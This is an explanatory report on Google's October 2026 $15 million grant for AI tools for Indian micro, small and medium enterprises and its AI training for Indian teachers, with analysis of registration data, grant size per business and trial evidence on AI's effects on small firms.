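# Google's $15 million for AI in small Indian businesses and its AI training for Indian teachers (October 2026)

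## What are India's MSMEs, and how are its teachers trained?

In October 2026 Google announced $15 million to back artificial intelligence (AI) tools for small businesses in India, and said it would expand its free AI training for Indian teachers. India has more than 100 million small businesses registered with the government and a little over 10 million schoolteachers. Officials classify the businesses by size as micro, small or medium enterprises (MSMEs).

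Large numbers in Indian sources are usually given in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so a "lakh crore" is a trillion. Commas are also placed differently, so 10 crore, or 100 million, is written 10,00,00,000.

### What counts as an MSME

An enterprise's class depends on its investment in plant, machinery or equipment and its annual turnover, and it must stay within the class's limits for both. A workshop with ₹1 crore of machinery and ₹12 crore in annual sales is a small enterprise because its turnover is too high for the micro class.

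On 1 April 2025, the government multiplied the investment limits by 2.5 and doubled the turnover limits. The Udyam Registration Portal, the official online register, lists the current limits and the number of enterprises in each class on 30 November 2026.

| Class | Investment up to (before April 2025) | Yearly turnover up to (before April 2025) | Registered enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | ₹2.5 crore (₹1 crore) | ₹10 crore (₹5 crore) | 102,022,163 |
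| Small | ₹25 crore (₹10 crore) | ₹100 crore (₹50 crore) | 546,880 |
| Medium | ₹125 crore (₹50 crore) | ₹500 crore (₹250 crore) | 42,149 |

Micro enterprises make up 99.4% of the classified total. The category is broad, because a micro enterprise can turn over up to ₹10 crore (roughly $1 million) a year. *From Enterprise to Empowerment* (2026), a government showcase of the sector from the Press Information Bureau, describes Villi, a basket maker in Nagaland who borrowed ₹1 lakh for raw materials and to expand, and now earns nearly ₹15,000 a month. It also describes Rigtech Infra, a company in Ranchi that supports 16 jobs and turns over ₹4–5 crore a year. Software that suits Rigtech Infra may be of no use to Villi.

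Retail and wholesale traders have also counted as MSMEs since July 2021, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Empowering the Grassroots Economy* (2026).

In August 2026 Parliament amended the Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises Development Act of 2006. The Act had defined the classes by investment alone and fixed the amounts in its text, although the government had used both investment and turnover since 2020. Under the amendment, the central government sets the limits by notification, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary, *The Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises Development (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026). The government can therefore change the limits again without returning to Parliament, which would alter the number of businesses counted as micro enterprises even if none opened or closed.

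### The register and what it counts

Udyam (Hindi for "enterprise") registration is free, voluntary and based on the owner's own declaration. The owner provides an Aadhaar number (the national identity number) and uploads no documents. The portal takes investment and turnover figures from government tax databases. The business then gets a permanent number and a certificate, neither of which needs renewal.

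That system suits businesses with tax records. In January 2023, the government opened a second route, the Udyam Assist Platform. It serves informal micro enterprises that are exempt from filing goods and services tax returns, according to *Enhancing MSME Competitiveness, Credit Access and Regional Spread* (2025), the Ministry of MSME's reply to a parliamentary question. Banks and other partner agencies help the owners register. Owners chiefly gain access to priority-sector lending, under which Indian banks must direct a set share of their loans to favoured groups.

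The two routes together passed 100 million registrations on 30 October 2026, and women led nearly 38% of the registered enterprises, according to Business Standard's *MSME registrations cross 100 million on Udyam portal, Udyam Assist Platform* (2026). The total rose from about 79 million in March to 102.7 million a month after that milestone, including 46.1 million through Udyam Assist. A rise of about 30% in eight months is unlikely to come only from new businesses, so most of it is probably existing ones signing up.

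The portal's employment figure of 455 million jobs needs more caution. India had 643 million workers in total in 2023–24, according to Reserve Bank data cited by the Press Information Bureau (2025), so MSMEs would account for about seven in ten. Yet the government also calls MSMEs the second-largest source of employment after agriculture. If agriculture employed even more people, the two together would have over 900 million workers, far more than the national total. The portal's figure adds up the headcounts that owners declared, and because registration never lapses, outdated or overstated headcounts can remain in the total.

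A yearly survey by the statistics ministry is a better guide to the sector's smallest businesses. It covers unincorporated businesses, which are not legally companies, outside farming. Surabhi (2026) reported in *ASUSE 2025* that there were 79.2 million of them in 2025, and Outlook Money's *Unincorporated Sector Jobs Rise 6.18 Per Cent In 2025* reported that they had 128 million workers. Because the survey leaves out incorporated companies, the real number of MSME jobs is probably well above 128 million, though probably also well below 455 million.

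Official sources usually put MSMEs' share at 31.1% of GDP, 35.4% of manufacturing and 48.58% of exports. The Press Information Bureau's *The Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises Development (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) attributes these figures to the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26. The GDP figure is older, however. In another parliamentary reply, the Ministry of MSME gave 31.1% as the share for 2023–24, before the limits went up, and put the export share that year at 45.73%.

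### What most of them are like

The businesses in the survey have an average of 1.6 workers each. In January to March 2026, working owners made up 61% of the workforce in unincorporated enterprises and hired workers 25%, according to the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (2026). A business this small has no accounts department and nobody in charge of computers, so if it adopts an AI tool, the owner will have to learn it in between serving customers.

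The share of India's unincorporated enterprises using the internet for business rose from 26.7% in 2023–24 to 39.4% in 2025, according to the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation. About three in five still don't use it, though nearly every current AI product needs an internet connection.

Officials raise access to credit more often than any other problem. The Press Information Bureau acknowledges in *Empowering the Grassroots Economy* that a large proportion of micro enterprises have no official registration or documented financial history. Banks therefore have little information for judging these owners' loan applications. Total lending has still grown. Outstanding credit to MSMEs rose from ₹10 lakh crore in 2014–15 to over ₹38.35 lakh crore, the minister responsible, Jitan Ram Manjhi, told Parliament in August, according to The Pioneer's *Lok Sabha clears MSME Development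 Amendment Bill without debate* (2026). Around 80% of the outstanding loans of unincorporated enterprises came through institutional sources such as commercial banks and government schemes, according to the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation. These figures provide little information about owners who were refused a loan or never applied for one.

Late payment makes the shortage worse. By law, buyers must pay micro and small enterprises within 45 days, and a government portal takes complaints about buyers who do not. The Press Information Bureau reported that by June 2026 the portal had received 256,892 applications over claims worth ₹55,244 crore, and that the councils that hear the cases had disposed of 58,148.

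India's constitution recognizes 22 languages, and many business owners work only in their own. The government has had to adapt to this. Since June 2025, its main subsidy scheme for new micro enterprises has accepted applications in 19 regional languages as well as Hindi and English. An AI tool that works well only in English would not reach most of the people in the table's first row.

### Who employs and trains the teachers

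India had 10,273,020 school teachers in 2025–26, up from 9.5 million three years earlier, according to Careers360, which took the figures from the Ministry of Education's annual school census. The ministry's *Availability of Teachers in Schools* (2025) gives the latest available split by type of school, for 2024–25:

| Type of school | Schools | Teachers | Share of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1,013,322 | 5,149,771 | 51% |
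| Government-aided | 79,349 | 757,624 | 7% |
| Private | 339,583 | 3,962,114 | 39% |
| Other | 39,219 | 252,911 | 2% |

Government schools have about five teachers on average, and private schools nearly twelve. It is hard to send a teacher away on a course when only four others are left to run the school. Online courses avoid that problem if the teacher has a device, a connection and the time.

Government schools lost nearly 8.6 million pupils between 2023–24 and 2025–26, while recognised private schools without state aid gained more than 8.8 million, according to ThePrint's report on the census. Government schools still had more pupils in 2025–26, with 119 million against 99 million.

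India's teachers work for many employers rather than a single national one. State governments and local bodies employ most government-school teachers. The central government runs a few school chains, such as the Kendriya Vidyalayas, which mainly serve the children of its employees who can be transferred between postings. Aided schools are privately managed, but the state pays most of the salaries. Private schools hire on their own terms, and their pay and standards vary greatly.

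Before they start work, most teachers take a diploma or a Bachelor of Education degree at a college that follows the norms of a central regulator, the National Council for Teacher Education. After that, the states are mainly responsible for their training. Each state has a council for educational research and training, which designs courses, and district institutes, which deliver them. The traditional method is a cascade, in which experts train a small group who train a larger group, and so on down to the school. This is cheap, but some of the content tends to be lost before it reaches teachers.

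Some school boards, which set syllabuses and examinations, also train teachers. The largest national board, the Central Board of Secondary Education, requires teachers in its affiliated schools to complete 50 hours of training a year. Its affiliates include thousands of private schools that state training programmes often don't reach.

Two national programmes add to this. DIKSHA, which dates from 2017, is a free online platform with school lessons, digital textbooks and teacher courses in many Indian languages. States can also use it to run their own courses. NISHTHA, which began in 2019, is a training programme for teachers and school heads. It started as face-to-face workshops for elementary teachers. When schools closed in the pandemic, the organisers moved it onto DIKSHA, and they later added courses for secondary teachers and for early reading and arithmetic. India could therefore already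 offer a standard course to millions of teachers before any technology company offered them one on AI. On such a platform, it is much easier to count course completions than to find out whether anyone teaches differently afterwards.

The National Education Policy 2020, the central government's long-term plan for schools and universities, sets the direction for all of these bodies. It says every teacher should complete at least 50 hours of professional development a year, with some choice over the content. It calls for wider use of DIKSHA in teacher training, for training teachers to produce online material, and for a National Educational Technology Forum where governments and schools can compare what works. It lists AI among the new subjects that pupils should be taught at suitable stages. It also warns that digital teaching will do little good while so many pupils lack devices and internet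 connections.

The policy came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so it contains no guidance on what teachers should do about chatbots that can write a lesson plan or a pupil's essay. It is also not binding on the states, which share power over education with the central government. Tamil Nadu has rejected it and published its own. An outside provider such as Google, which offers teachers free short lessons through its AI Educator Series, therefore has to persuade states, boards and school chains one at a time, or appeal to teachers directly.

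### Grants, loans, investments and the parts of Google

Announcements of corporate money for India often lump together grants, loans and investments. A recipient keeps a grant, usually on condition of spending it on an agreed purpose. A loan must be repaid, normally with interest. An investor expects a return, either from a share in someone else's business or from an asset such as a factory or data centre.

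The government's own schemes for small firms include grants, loans and investments. Under PM Vishwakarma, a programme for traditional artisans, a craftsperson can get a grant of up to ₹15,000 as a voucher for tools. The same person can borrow up to ₹3 lakh at 5% interest in two instalments, the first repayable over 18 months and the second over 30. The Self-Reliant India Fund invests in private funds, which then buy stakes in growing firms. By May 2026 it had reached 761 MSMEs this way, a tiny fraction of those registered. Investors look for businesses that can grow and repay them many times over, and few basket makers or corner shops can do that.

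Google's money also comes from different parts of the company. Google itself makes the search engine, the Android operating system for phones, and Gemini, which is both a family of AI models and the assistant built on them. Its Google Cloud division rents computing power, storage and AI models to businesses and governments, so an Indian software firm that builds an app for shopkeepers may well be one of its customers.

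Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm, not an independent charity. Google's founders promised something like it when the company went public in 2004, and it started work the following year. It gives grants, mostly to nonprofits, and lends them Google employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they help build a product. Google funds it and decides its priorities, which in recent years have leaned heavily towards AI.

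Google has committed $15 billion to digital and AI infrastructure in India, including an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, according to Rediff's *How Google Sees AI Driving India's Economic Growth* (2026). This investment is the largest sum Google has committed to India, a thousand times the $15 million for small businesses. Google expects to earn it back by selling what the data centres produce.

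## What did Google announce in October 2026, and how large is it?

The $15 million for small businesses comes from Google.org. It goes to The/Nudge, an Indian nonprofit, to help MSMEs get formal credit, find new markets and handle compliance, according to *Google Announces $15 Million Funding for Indian MSMEs* (Nayak, 2026), a short report in the Odisha news outlet Pragativadi. Nayak's report appeared on 16 October, but Domain-b's *Google expands agricultural AI and backs $15 million MSME initiative* (2026) had covered the news the previous afternoon.

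The $15 million goes to a nonprofit, and the businesses are supposed to get help rather than cash. Nayak's headline calls it funding for MSMEs, so owners who read only the headline might think they can apply for the money. Domain-b wrote that Google.org "commits $15 million to support AI solutions for Indian MSMEs", which is closer to what Nayak goes on to describe.

Domain-b reported the commitment alongside an expansion of satellite-based farm monitoring by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while Nayak reported it alongside the teacher training, so Google seems to have released several pieces of news at about the same time.

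### Who gets the money

Nayak doesn't use the word "grant", but this is almost certainly one, since that is how Google.org usually supports nonprofits.

The/Nudge is based in Bengaluru and works to reduce poverty. It runs some programmes itself and backs other nonprofits and startups, partly through prize competitions. It could therefore hire engineers to build one tool for everyone, or split the money among a dozen or more developers who each build their own. Nayak does not report which it plans to do.

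The three aims are also broad. Formal credit means loans from banks and other regulated lenders rather than from moneylenders, relatives or suppliers. Compliance covers registrations, licences and tax returns. The aims are results an owner might want, and makers of many kinds of software could claim to serve them.

### What Google said about teachers

Google is expanding the AI Educator Series, which it launched in May, through partnerships with the Ministry of Skill Development and with state governments including Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Sikkim. Nayak also reports a new self-paced online course. It was available only in English at first, and Google planned versions in six Indian languages for later in October.

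Nayak doesn't give a budget or a number of teachers for this training. A few weeks earlier, at the United Nations General Assembly, Google.org had committed $4 million to Digital Promise, an American education nonprofit, for the same series (Johnson, 2026, *Expanding free AI training for educators*). That money isn't specific to India, so it can't be counted as the Indian teachers' share.

Google is also supporting educators in 100 Atal Tinkering Labs, which are government-funded school workshops where pupils build things with electronics and 3D printers. India has about 10,000 of these labs, so this covers roughly 1% of them. The teachers use ATL Saathi, an app that runs on Gemini. Google had already launched the app in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils AI Initiatives Across Education & Health* (2026). Nayak also describes a collaboration on AI research with IIT Bombay,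 one of the country's leading engineering universities.

### Missing details

Nayak names no speaker or event and quotes nobody from Google. The report also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the commitment:

- how many businesses The/Nudge is meant to reach
- over how many years Google.org will pay
- which tools the money will pay for, and who will build them
- whether those tools have to use Google's own AI models
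- how a business owner would get access to them
- how anyone will measure whether they worked.

The missing target is the most serious gap, because Google.org has set targets for other grants of similar size. It gave $10 million to AVPN, a network of Asian funders, to train 720,000 workers and 100,000 MSMEs across the Asia-Pacific region, according to Google's *Preparing Asia Pacific’s workforce for the AI future*. In January 2026 it pledged about $10 million to Wadhwani AI, an Indian nonprofit that builds AI for public services. That grant was meant to benefit 75 million students and 1.8 million educators by 2027, according to Entrepreneur India's *Google.org Pledges INR 85 Cr to Wadhwani AI to Boost Education* (2026). Outsiders may doubt these targets, but they can at least compare the results with them.

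If Google.org pays the $15 million over three years, The/Nudge will get $5 million a year, or $3 million a year if it pays over five.

After the announcement, on 28 October, Google India vice-president Preeti Lobana called AI an "economic equaliser" and promoted its potential for smaller firms, Rediff reported. In November, Google committed $5 million to IIT Kharagpur, another engineering university, for AI research, training and campus infrastructure, according to The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026). This commitment is separate from the $15 million.

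### The sum in rupees

Nayak puts the rupee value at about ₹1,420 crore, which is ten times too high. Fifteen million dollars is 1.5 crore dollars, so ₹1,420 crore would require an exchange rate of about ₹947 to the dollar. A value of ₹142 crore implies a believable rate of ₹94.7. The Pioneer equated $5 million with around ₹46 crore in November, or ₹92 to the dollar, which would make the grant worth ₹138 crore. About ₹140 crore is a fair round figure.

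This is more than a typing error for a reader who thinks in rupees, because ₹1,420 crore would be about $150 million.

Google also pledged $15 million to small Indian firms in 2021. That was then worth nearly ₹109 crore, according to Tech Observer's *Google pledges Rs 109 crore to small and micro enterprises in India* (2021). The 2026 pledge is worth more in rupees only because the rupee has fallen since.

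### The sum per business

The grant would come to 15 cents, or ₹14, per business if it were divided equally among the 100 million registered businesses. The/Nudge will presumably aim to reach far fewer, so the amount per business would be larger.

| Businesses reached | Share of those registered | Dollars each | Rupees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $1,500 | ₹140,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | $150 | ₹14,000 |
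| 1 million | 1% | $15 | ₹1,400 |
| 10 million | 10% | $1.50 | ₹140 |
| 100 million | 100% | $0.15 | ₹14 |

If The/Nudge reached 100,000 businesses, it would have about ₹14,000 to spend on each, slightly less than the ₹15,000 tool voucher an artisan can get under PM Vishwakarma. The other 99.9% of registered businesses would get nothing. If it reached a million, it would have about ₹1,400 for each, which might cover a few months of mobile data.

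### Compared with other budgets

The Ministry of MSME had a budget of a little over ₹23,000 crore for 2025–26. The whole grant is about 0.6% of that, or about 0.2% a year if Google.org spreads its payments over three years.

The $15 million is also 0.1% of Google's $15 billion infrastructure plan for India, though the comparison is a bit unfair because the plan is an investment, not a gift.

The grant is large compared with Google.org's other giving. In the same week, Google.org awarded $36 million to 17 organisations using AI in climate and health research, according to Johnson (2026), in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*. That averages about $2.1 million each, and The/Nudge is due to get seven times as much. Around the company's 25th anniversary, Google announced that Google.org's total support in India had passed $50 million. The new grant equals 30% of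 that.

Although $15 million is a lot of money for one nonprofit, it is too little to hand out usefully among 100 million businesses. It could still be enough to build something that many of them share.

### Why a sum per business can mislead

Dividing a grant by the number of businesses assumes that each one costs about the same to help. That is true of vouchers, but much of the cost of software can come before anyone uses it, in engineering, translation, testing and connecting to banks' systems. Adding another user may then cost little.

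Suppose it costs *F* dollars to build a tool and *c* dollars to sign up and support each business. The number of businesses that $15 million can reach is then:

*n* = (15,000,000 − *F*) / *c*

If building the tool cost $5 million, the remaining $10 million would cover 100,000 businesses at $100 each, a million at $10 or 10 million at $1. These costs are invented, but they show how much depends on *c*. Halving the building cost would reach only a quarter more businesses, while cutting the cost of each sign-up from $100 to $10 would reach ten times as many. A dollar might be enough if owners find an app and work it out for themselves, but it will cost much more if someone has to visit the shop and sit with the owner.

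By comparison, the $10 million Wadhwani AI grant comes to about 13 cents each when spread over 75 million students. That would buy a pupil almost nothing, but Wadhwani AI plans to add adaptive learning, software that adjusts to each learner, to platforms the government already owns, so it doesn't have to find users one by one. Google's *Building the Future of Learning* names two of these platforms: SWAYAM, a national site for online courses, and POSHAN Tracker, which workers at government childcare and nutrition centres use. The 13-cent figure can also make the grant look better than it is, because a student who opens the platform and learns nothing extra may still count towards the 75 million.

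The/Nudge would need a similar shortcut, but it isn't clear that one exists for small businesses, because the same software would have to suit a great many of them. For example, a tool for filing goods and services tax returns would be little use to the 46.1 million enterprises on the Udyam Assist Platform, which don't have to file them.

Owners would also have to be online. In 2025, 39% of unincorporated enterprises, or roughly 31 million, used the internet for business. The poorest and smallest businesses are probably underrepresented among them.

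Software can turn an owner's payment records into a tidy loan application, but a bank still decides whether to lend. If banks trusted these applications, the extra lending could far exceed the grant. A 0.1% rise in outstanding credit to MSMEs would mean more than ₹3,800 crore in extra loans, about 27 times what Google.org is giving. Owners would have spent time on better paperwork and still have no loan if banks ignored them.

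Each use of an AI model costs more than a use of ordinary software, because the model has to do fresh computing for every answer. If a million owners each asked one question a day and an answer cost a tenth of a cent, the bill would be $365,000 a year. At one cent an answer, it would be $3.65 million a year, which would use up the entire grant in just over four years even if building the tool had cost nothing. AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, generally need more computing than a single answer does. For the tools to outlast the grant, the owners, the banks that gain customers, the government or Google will have to pay for them.

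## What can AI tools do for a small Indian business, and what have trials found?

An AI tool can take over some of the writing, talking and arithmetic involved in running a business, which in a very small business usually falls to the owner. The/Nudge's three aims of credit, new markets and compliance all involve this kind of work.

### The main uses

An online marketplace needs a title, a description and pictures for every product. The owner photographs the item and types or speaks its material, sizes and price. An AI model then drafts the listing and can translate it into Hindi, Tamil or English within seconds. If the photograph and details leave something out, the model may fill the gap with a plausible mistake, such as describing a shiny polyester sari as "pure silk", which leads the buyer to return it. Translation mistakes are harder to catch, because an owner who needs a Tamil description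 often can't read Tamil well enough to check it.

Answering customers is probably the easiest use to start with, since so many Indian shops already take orders by chat. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has built an AI agent into WhatsApp's free business app (*Introducing Business AI on WhatsApp for Small Businesses in India*, 2026). Once the owner has switched it on by following a few guided steps, the agent answers customers using the shop's profile and product catalogue. It can also recommend products and book appointments, and the owner can take over a chat at any point. The agent needs an up-to-date catalogue, because if the owner raises a price in the shop but not in the catalogue, it will give customers the old price.

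In its announcement, Meta quotes the founder of The Purple Sunset, a gift-hamper business, who reports a 40% increase in sales. Meta chose the examples, so owners who tried the agent and stopped using it are unlikely to appear.

Voice tools help owners and customers who read little. Typically, software turns the speech into text, a model writes an answer, and more software reads it aloud, though some newer models work on the sound directly. Gemini Live, Google's spoken assistant, supports 25 Indian languages, including Bhojpuri, according to *Google Launches AI Tools, Partnerships for India* (2026), but it may not work equally well in all of them. In a noisy market, it might mistake a customer's "fifteen metres" for "fifty metres".

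To keep books with an AI tool, the owner photographs a bill or speaks a sale into a phone. The tool picks out the date, amount, supplier and tax number, categorizes the entry and compares it with bank and payment-app records. At the end of the month it can draft a tax return for the owner or an accountant to check and file, though the owner remains responsible for it. The tool needs a record of every transaction, including cash sales, which are the easiest to leave out. It also has to separate the family's spending from the shop's when both go through one account. India dropped its 12% and 28% goods and services tax rates for most products in September 2025, and a model that relies on older text may still apply them.

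Lenders and other funders often want a business plan, and many owners struggle with what *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI planning tool in a small business centre, calls "the language of business". A chatbot can turn an owner's plain account into that language, but it can't supply two years of sales figures that nobody wrote down. If it makes some up, the owner has put false numbers in a loan application. India's public-sector banks now use a digital Credit Assessment Model, which appraises MSME loans from verified data, according to the Press Information Bureau. Polished writing may therefore matter less than it used to, and an owner applying through that system needs records more than a well-written plan.

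Demand forecasting needs the most data. The software uses patterns in past sales of each product, along with prices, festivals and perhaps the weather, to estimate how much to buy or make. Ideally it has several years of records, so that Diwali appears more than once. Its estimates can be too low if the records don't show when a product was out of stock, because it will count the missing sales as a lack of demand.

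Forecasting is also harder for items that sell in small numbers. If customers buy independently of one another, monthly sales of an item that sells *n* units on average will vary by about √*n* by chance. That is 100 units, or 1%, for an item that sells 10,000 a month, and two units, or 50%, for one that sells four. Better software can't predict this variation, so a tailor with a few dozen orders a month has little to gain from even a free forecasting tool.

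### A tailoring shop, worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. A tailor works 26 days a month and gets 40 WhatsApp messages a day about prices, opening hours and whether a garment is ready. Each takes a minute and a half to answer, so answering them takes an hour a day. The tailor also spends four hours a month writing posts about new designs and six hours on the accounts.

An AI tool handles half of the tailor's messages, which saves 13 hours a month. It also saves three hours on posts and two on accounts, but the tailor spends six hours checking its work.

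| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Hours the tool saves | 18 |
| Hours spent checking it | 6 |
| Net hours saved | 12 |
| Value of those hours at ₹100 each | ₹1,200 |
| Subscription and extra mobile data | ₹500 |
| Gain before any mistakes | ₹700 |

One night a customer asks whether an embroidered wedding blouse can be ready in three days. The tool replies yes because the catalogue lists three days for a blouse, but embroidery takes ten. To meet the date, the tailor pays an outside embroiderer ₹2,100 more than the work would normally cost, which cancels out three months of gains.

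The tool sends about 520 answers a month, or 1,560 in three months. To break even, it can make at most one mistake of this size per 1,560 answers, an error rate of about 0.06%. The tailor could lose money even if almost all the answers are right, although most mistakes would cost far less.

The tailor could set the tool to pass every question about delivery dates to a person. If answering those questions takes up three of the 12 hours saved, the monthly gain falls from ₹700 to ₹400, but the tailor avoids the expensive mistake. The safer setting earns more if the tool would otherwise make that mistake more often than once every seven months.

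The value of the saved time is also uncertain. Twelve hours are worth ₹1,200 only if the tailor has paid sewing to fill them. Otherwise, the tailor pays ₹500 a month for free time that may be welcome but earns nothing. If quick replies at night brought in two more orders a month at ₹300 profit each, however, the gain would nearly double.

### What Google showed at Cloud Day

At its Cloud Day India in New Delhi on 28 October 2026, Google Cloud demonstrated Gemini, its Workspace office software, data analysis tools and cloud infrastructure to more than 600 people, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud Showcases AI-Powered Growth Opportunities For Indian SMBs* (2026). Much of the pitch was about AI agents that can search a company's data, connect its systems and carry out tasks with little human help. Google Cloud also described an "AI Value Gap", which it blamed on scattered data,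 old technology and doubts about the return on investment.

The audience were founders, managing directors and technology leaders from "fast-growing SMBs and mid-market enterprises". SMB means small and medium-sized business, a looser label than MSME that leaves out "micro". One featured customer, the clothing brand Siyaram's, uses Google's tools to forecast demand for more than 40,000 products and to produce marketing material. Siyaram's is a listed company with the long sales records that forecasting needs. Its annual sales are well above the ₹500 crore limit for a medium enterprise, so it isn't an MSME. A business with 1.6 workers, the average in the government's survey of unincorporated enterprises, has no technology leader or old systems to connect.

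In a speech at this event, Preeti Lobana called AI an "economic equaliser". Lobana argued that it gives the leanest teams the same intelligence, speed, capability and security as a large global enterprise, according to Business Standard's *AI an economic equaliser, tech at its best when inclusive* (2026). Lobana acknowledged that many growing businesses fear AI will require big IT teams and a lot of money.

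This is mostly right about access. A tailor with a cheap smartphone can use much the same AI model as a large company, often for free, and no small shop could have hired the staff to match it. But equal access will narrow the gap between businesses only if weaker firms gain more from AI than stronger ones do.

### What the trials found

The best-known test, a randomised trial, began in Kenya in 2023. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners, in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and gave a randomly chosen half an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Because the choice was random, they could credit later differences between the groups to the AI. Four in five owners had never used a generative AI tool, according to the researchers' account, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

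*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, found that the AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. The effects on the two groups differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread).

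The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the owners chose to follow. Otis and colleagues found no sign that struggling owners asked worse questions or got worse advice. A chatbot might suggest advertising, cutting prices and dropping a slow-selling product in one reply, and choosing among these takes judgement that a struggling owner may lack. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, also treats the owner's expertise as one of the conditions that affect whether AI helps or harms.

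The trial could have missed a modest average benefit. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with *n* people in each of two groups can reliably detect an average effect of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations or more, which is 0.22 with 320 in each group. Surveying owners before and after can make somewhat smaller effects detectable. The estimates for stronger and weaker firms are less certain because they rest on smaller groups. AI models have also improved enormously since 2023, so an AI adviser today would probably give better advice, though it is less clear that owners would be better at choosing which advice to follow.

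Results look more encouraging where the AI does a job instead of giving advice. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border online marketplace, where most of the hundreds of thousands of sellers are small businesses. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the marketplace added AI to different parts of its service for some buyers or products but not others.

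| What the AI did | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers' questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales up by as much as 16.3% |
| Interpreted what buyers searched for | Ordinary search software | Sales up roughly 2–3% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Mostly human work | Sales up roughly 2–3% |
| Helped sellers contest disputed card payments | Mostly human work | Success rate up 15% |
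| Translated live chats | Mostly human work | Buyer satisfaction up 5.2% |

AI helped less with advertising, and at least one of the two uses tested had no detectable effect on sales. Across the experiments, the gains came from more people buying, and each buyer spent about the same. Fang and colleagues found no rise in returns or fall in ratings, so the AI does not seem to have led people to buy things they regretted.

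The chatbot's result stands out because buyers without it had nobody to ask. Customers of a one-person shop have the same problem late at night or when the owner is busy with someone else. Answering questions is therefore the most promising of the five uses for a micro enterprise, at least where the catalogue is good enough to answer from.

A small Indian firm shouldn't expect the same 16.3%, though. The marketplace's own engineers built and maintained the tools, so sellers did not need to learn much. The study also measured buyers' spending on the marketplace, not sellers' profits. Fang and colleagues note that some of the gain may disappear if every seller adopts a chatbot, because they would be competing for the same customers. One of the five researchers worked for the marketplace, and two others were paid or unpaid consultants to it.

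These trials give mixed support to Lobana's claim. In Kenya, where owners had to decide what to do with the advice, AI appears to have widened the gap. On the marketplace, smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. AI may do more to narrow the gap when it does a task for the owner than when it gives the owner another decision to make.

### Evidence from India

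India still seems to lack a published randomised trial of how AI affects the profits of very small firms. The closest thing is *Effects of AI Adoption on Women Entrepreneurs*, a field study by Saath Charitable Trust, an Ahmedabad nonprofit. Google.org helped pay for the training through a fund run by AVPN, the Asian funders' network, and the Asian Development Bank also contributed.

Saath's staff went door to door and to roadside stalls in six cities in Gujarat, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, and trained 50,000 women who run small businesses. The course had three two-hour sessions. The women learned to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's assistant on WhatsApp to write things like product descriptions, messages to customers and application letters. Researchers then spoke to 382 of them, about half in group discussions and half in interviews of around 15 minutes.

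| What the women reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using AI at least once a week | 68.8% |
| Saving time | 71% |
| Better marketing | 65.6% |
| Reaching customers better | 37.5% |
| Higher sales | 20.3% |

Far more women saved time than sold more, and Saath Charitable Trust describes the income gains as "still negligible". That fits the tailor's case, where spare hours bring in no income until there is paid work to fill them. Even the 20.3% may overstate AI's effect. The study had no comparison group, and some of the several hundred businesses would probably have had a good few months anyway. The organisation that had trained the women for free also questioned them soon after the course ended, which gave them some reason to answer favourably.

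The course taught the women how to use AI to find government schemes, but 72% of those in the study had not searched for any. This finding is less flattering to the course than the others, and so perhaps more believable. Knowing how to search is evidently not enough if the owner is busy or doubts that applying will lead anywhere.

Several trials elsewhere should say more:

- In Tanzania, researchers are testing voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners, to see whether they help people get and use digital credit, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), a registry entry for a Tanzanian experiment of the same kind, dates from this summer.
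- In Uganda, business owners in Kampala have an AI mentor designed to help them understand customers and raise demand, and the researchers will compare them with an equal group who don't, as set out by Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*.
- In Chile, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) describes a test of a short online course that combines AI with basics such as marketing and stock control.
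- In Pakistan, 200 women will take part in a pilot of a business adviser for people who cannot read, described in J-PAL's *AI Saathi*.

The Pakistani pilot is the closest to the needs of India's poorest owners, but it splits the women into four groups of 50. By the same rule of thumb, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects above about 0.56 standard deviations. The pilot can show whether the women use and understand the adviser, but probably not whether they earn more, which is why the researchers plan a larger trial afterwards.

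### How many firms already use AI

Surveys of Indian businesses give wildly different answers, and it helps to know who ran them.

The lowest figure comes from a World Bank survey, in which 23.4% of Indian firms said they used AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States (Basu, 2026, *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*). The World Bank (2026) paid for the survey and has no AI product to sell. The survey covers formal businesses, so it leaves out most of the smallest ones.

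The Confederation of Indian Industry, a business lobby, and the Indian School of Business found a much higher figure in a joint study. Of the 2,919 MSMEs they surveyed, 65.8% used AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). The firms volunteered to take part and, according to the study, do not represent all Indian MSMEs. Owners who are online, belong to business networks and have time for a questionnaire are more likely than most to have tried a chatbot.

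PayNearby, a company that provides digital payments through small shops, found an even higher share in its own survey of retailers in small towns and villages. According to Asianet Newsable, 71% had used AI tools in their business. That figure may include retailers who used a tool only once, so it doesn't show how many use AI regularly.

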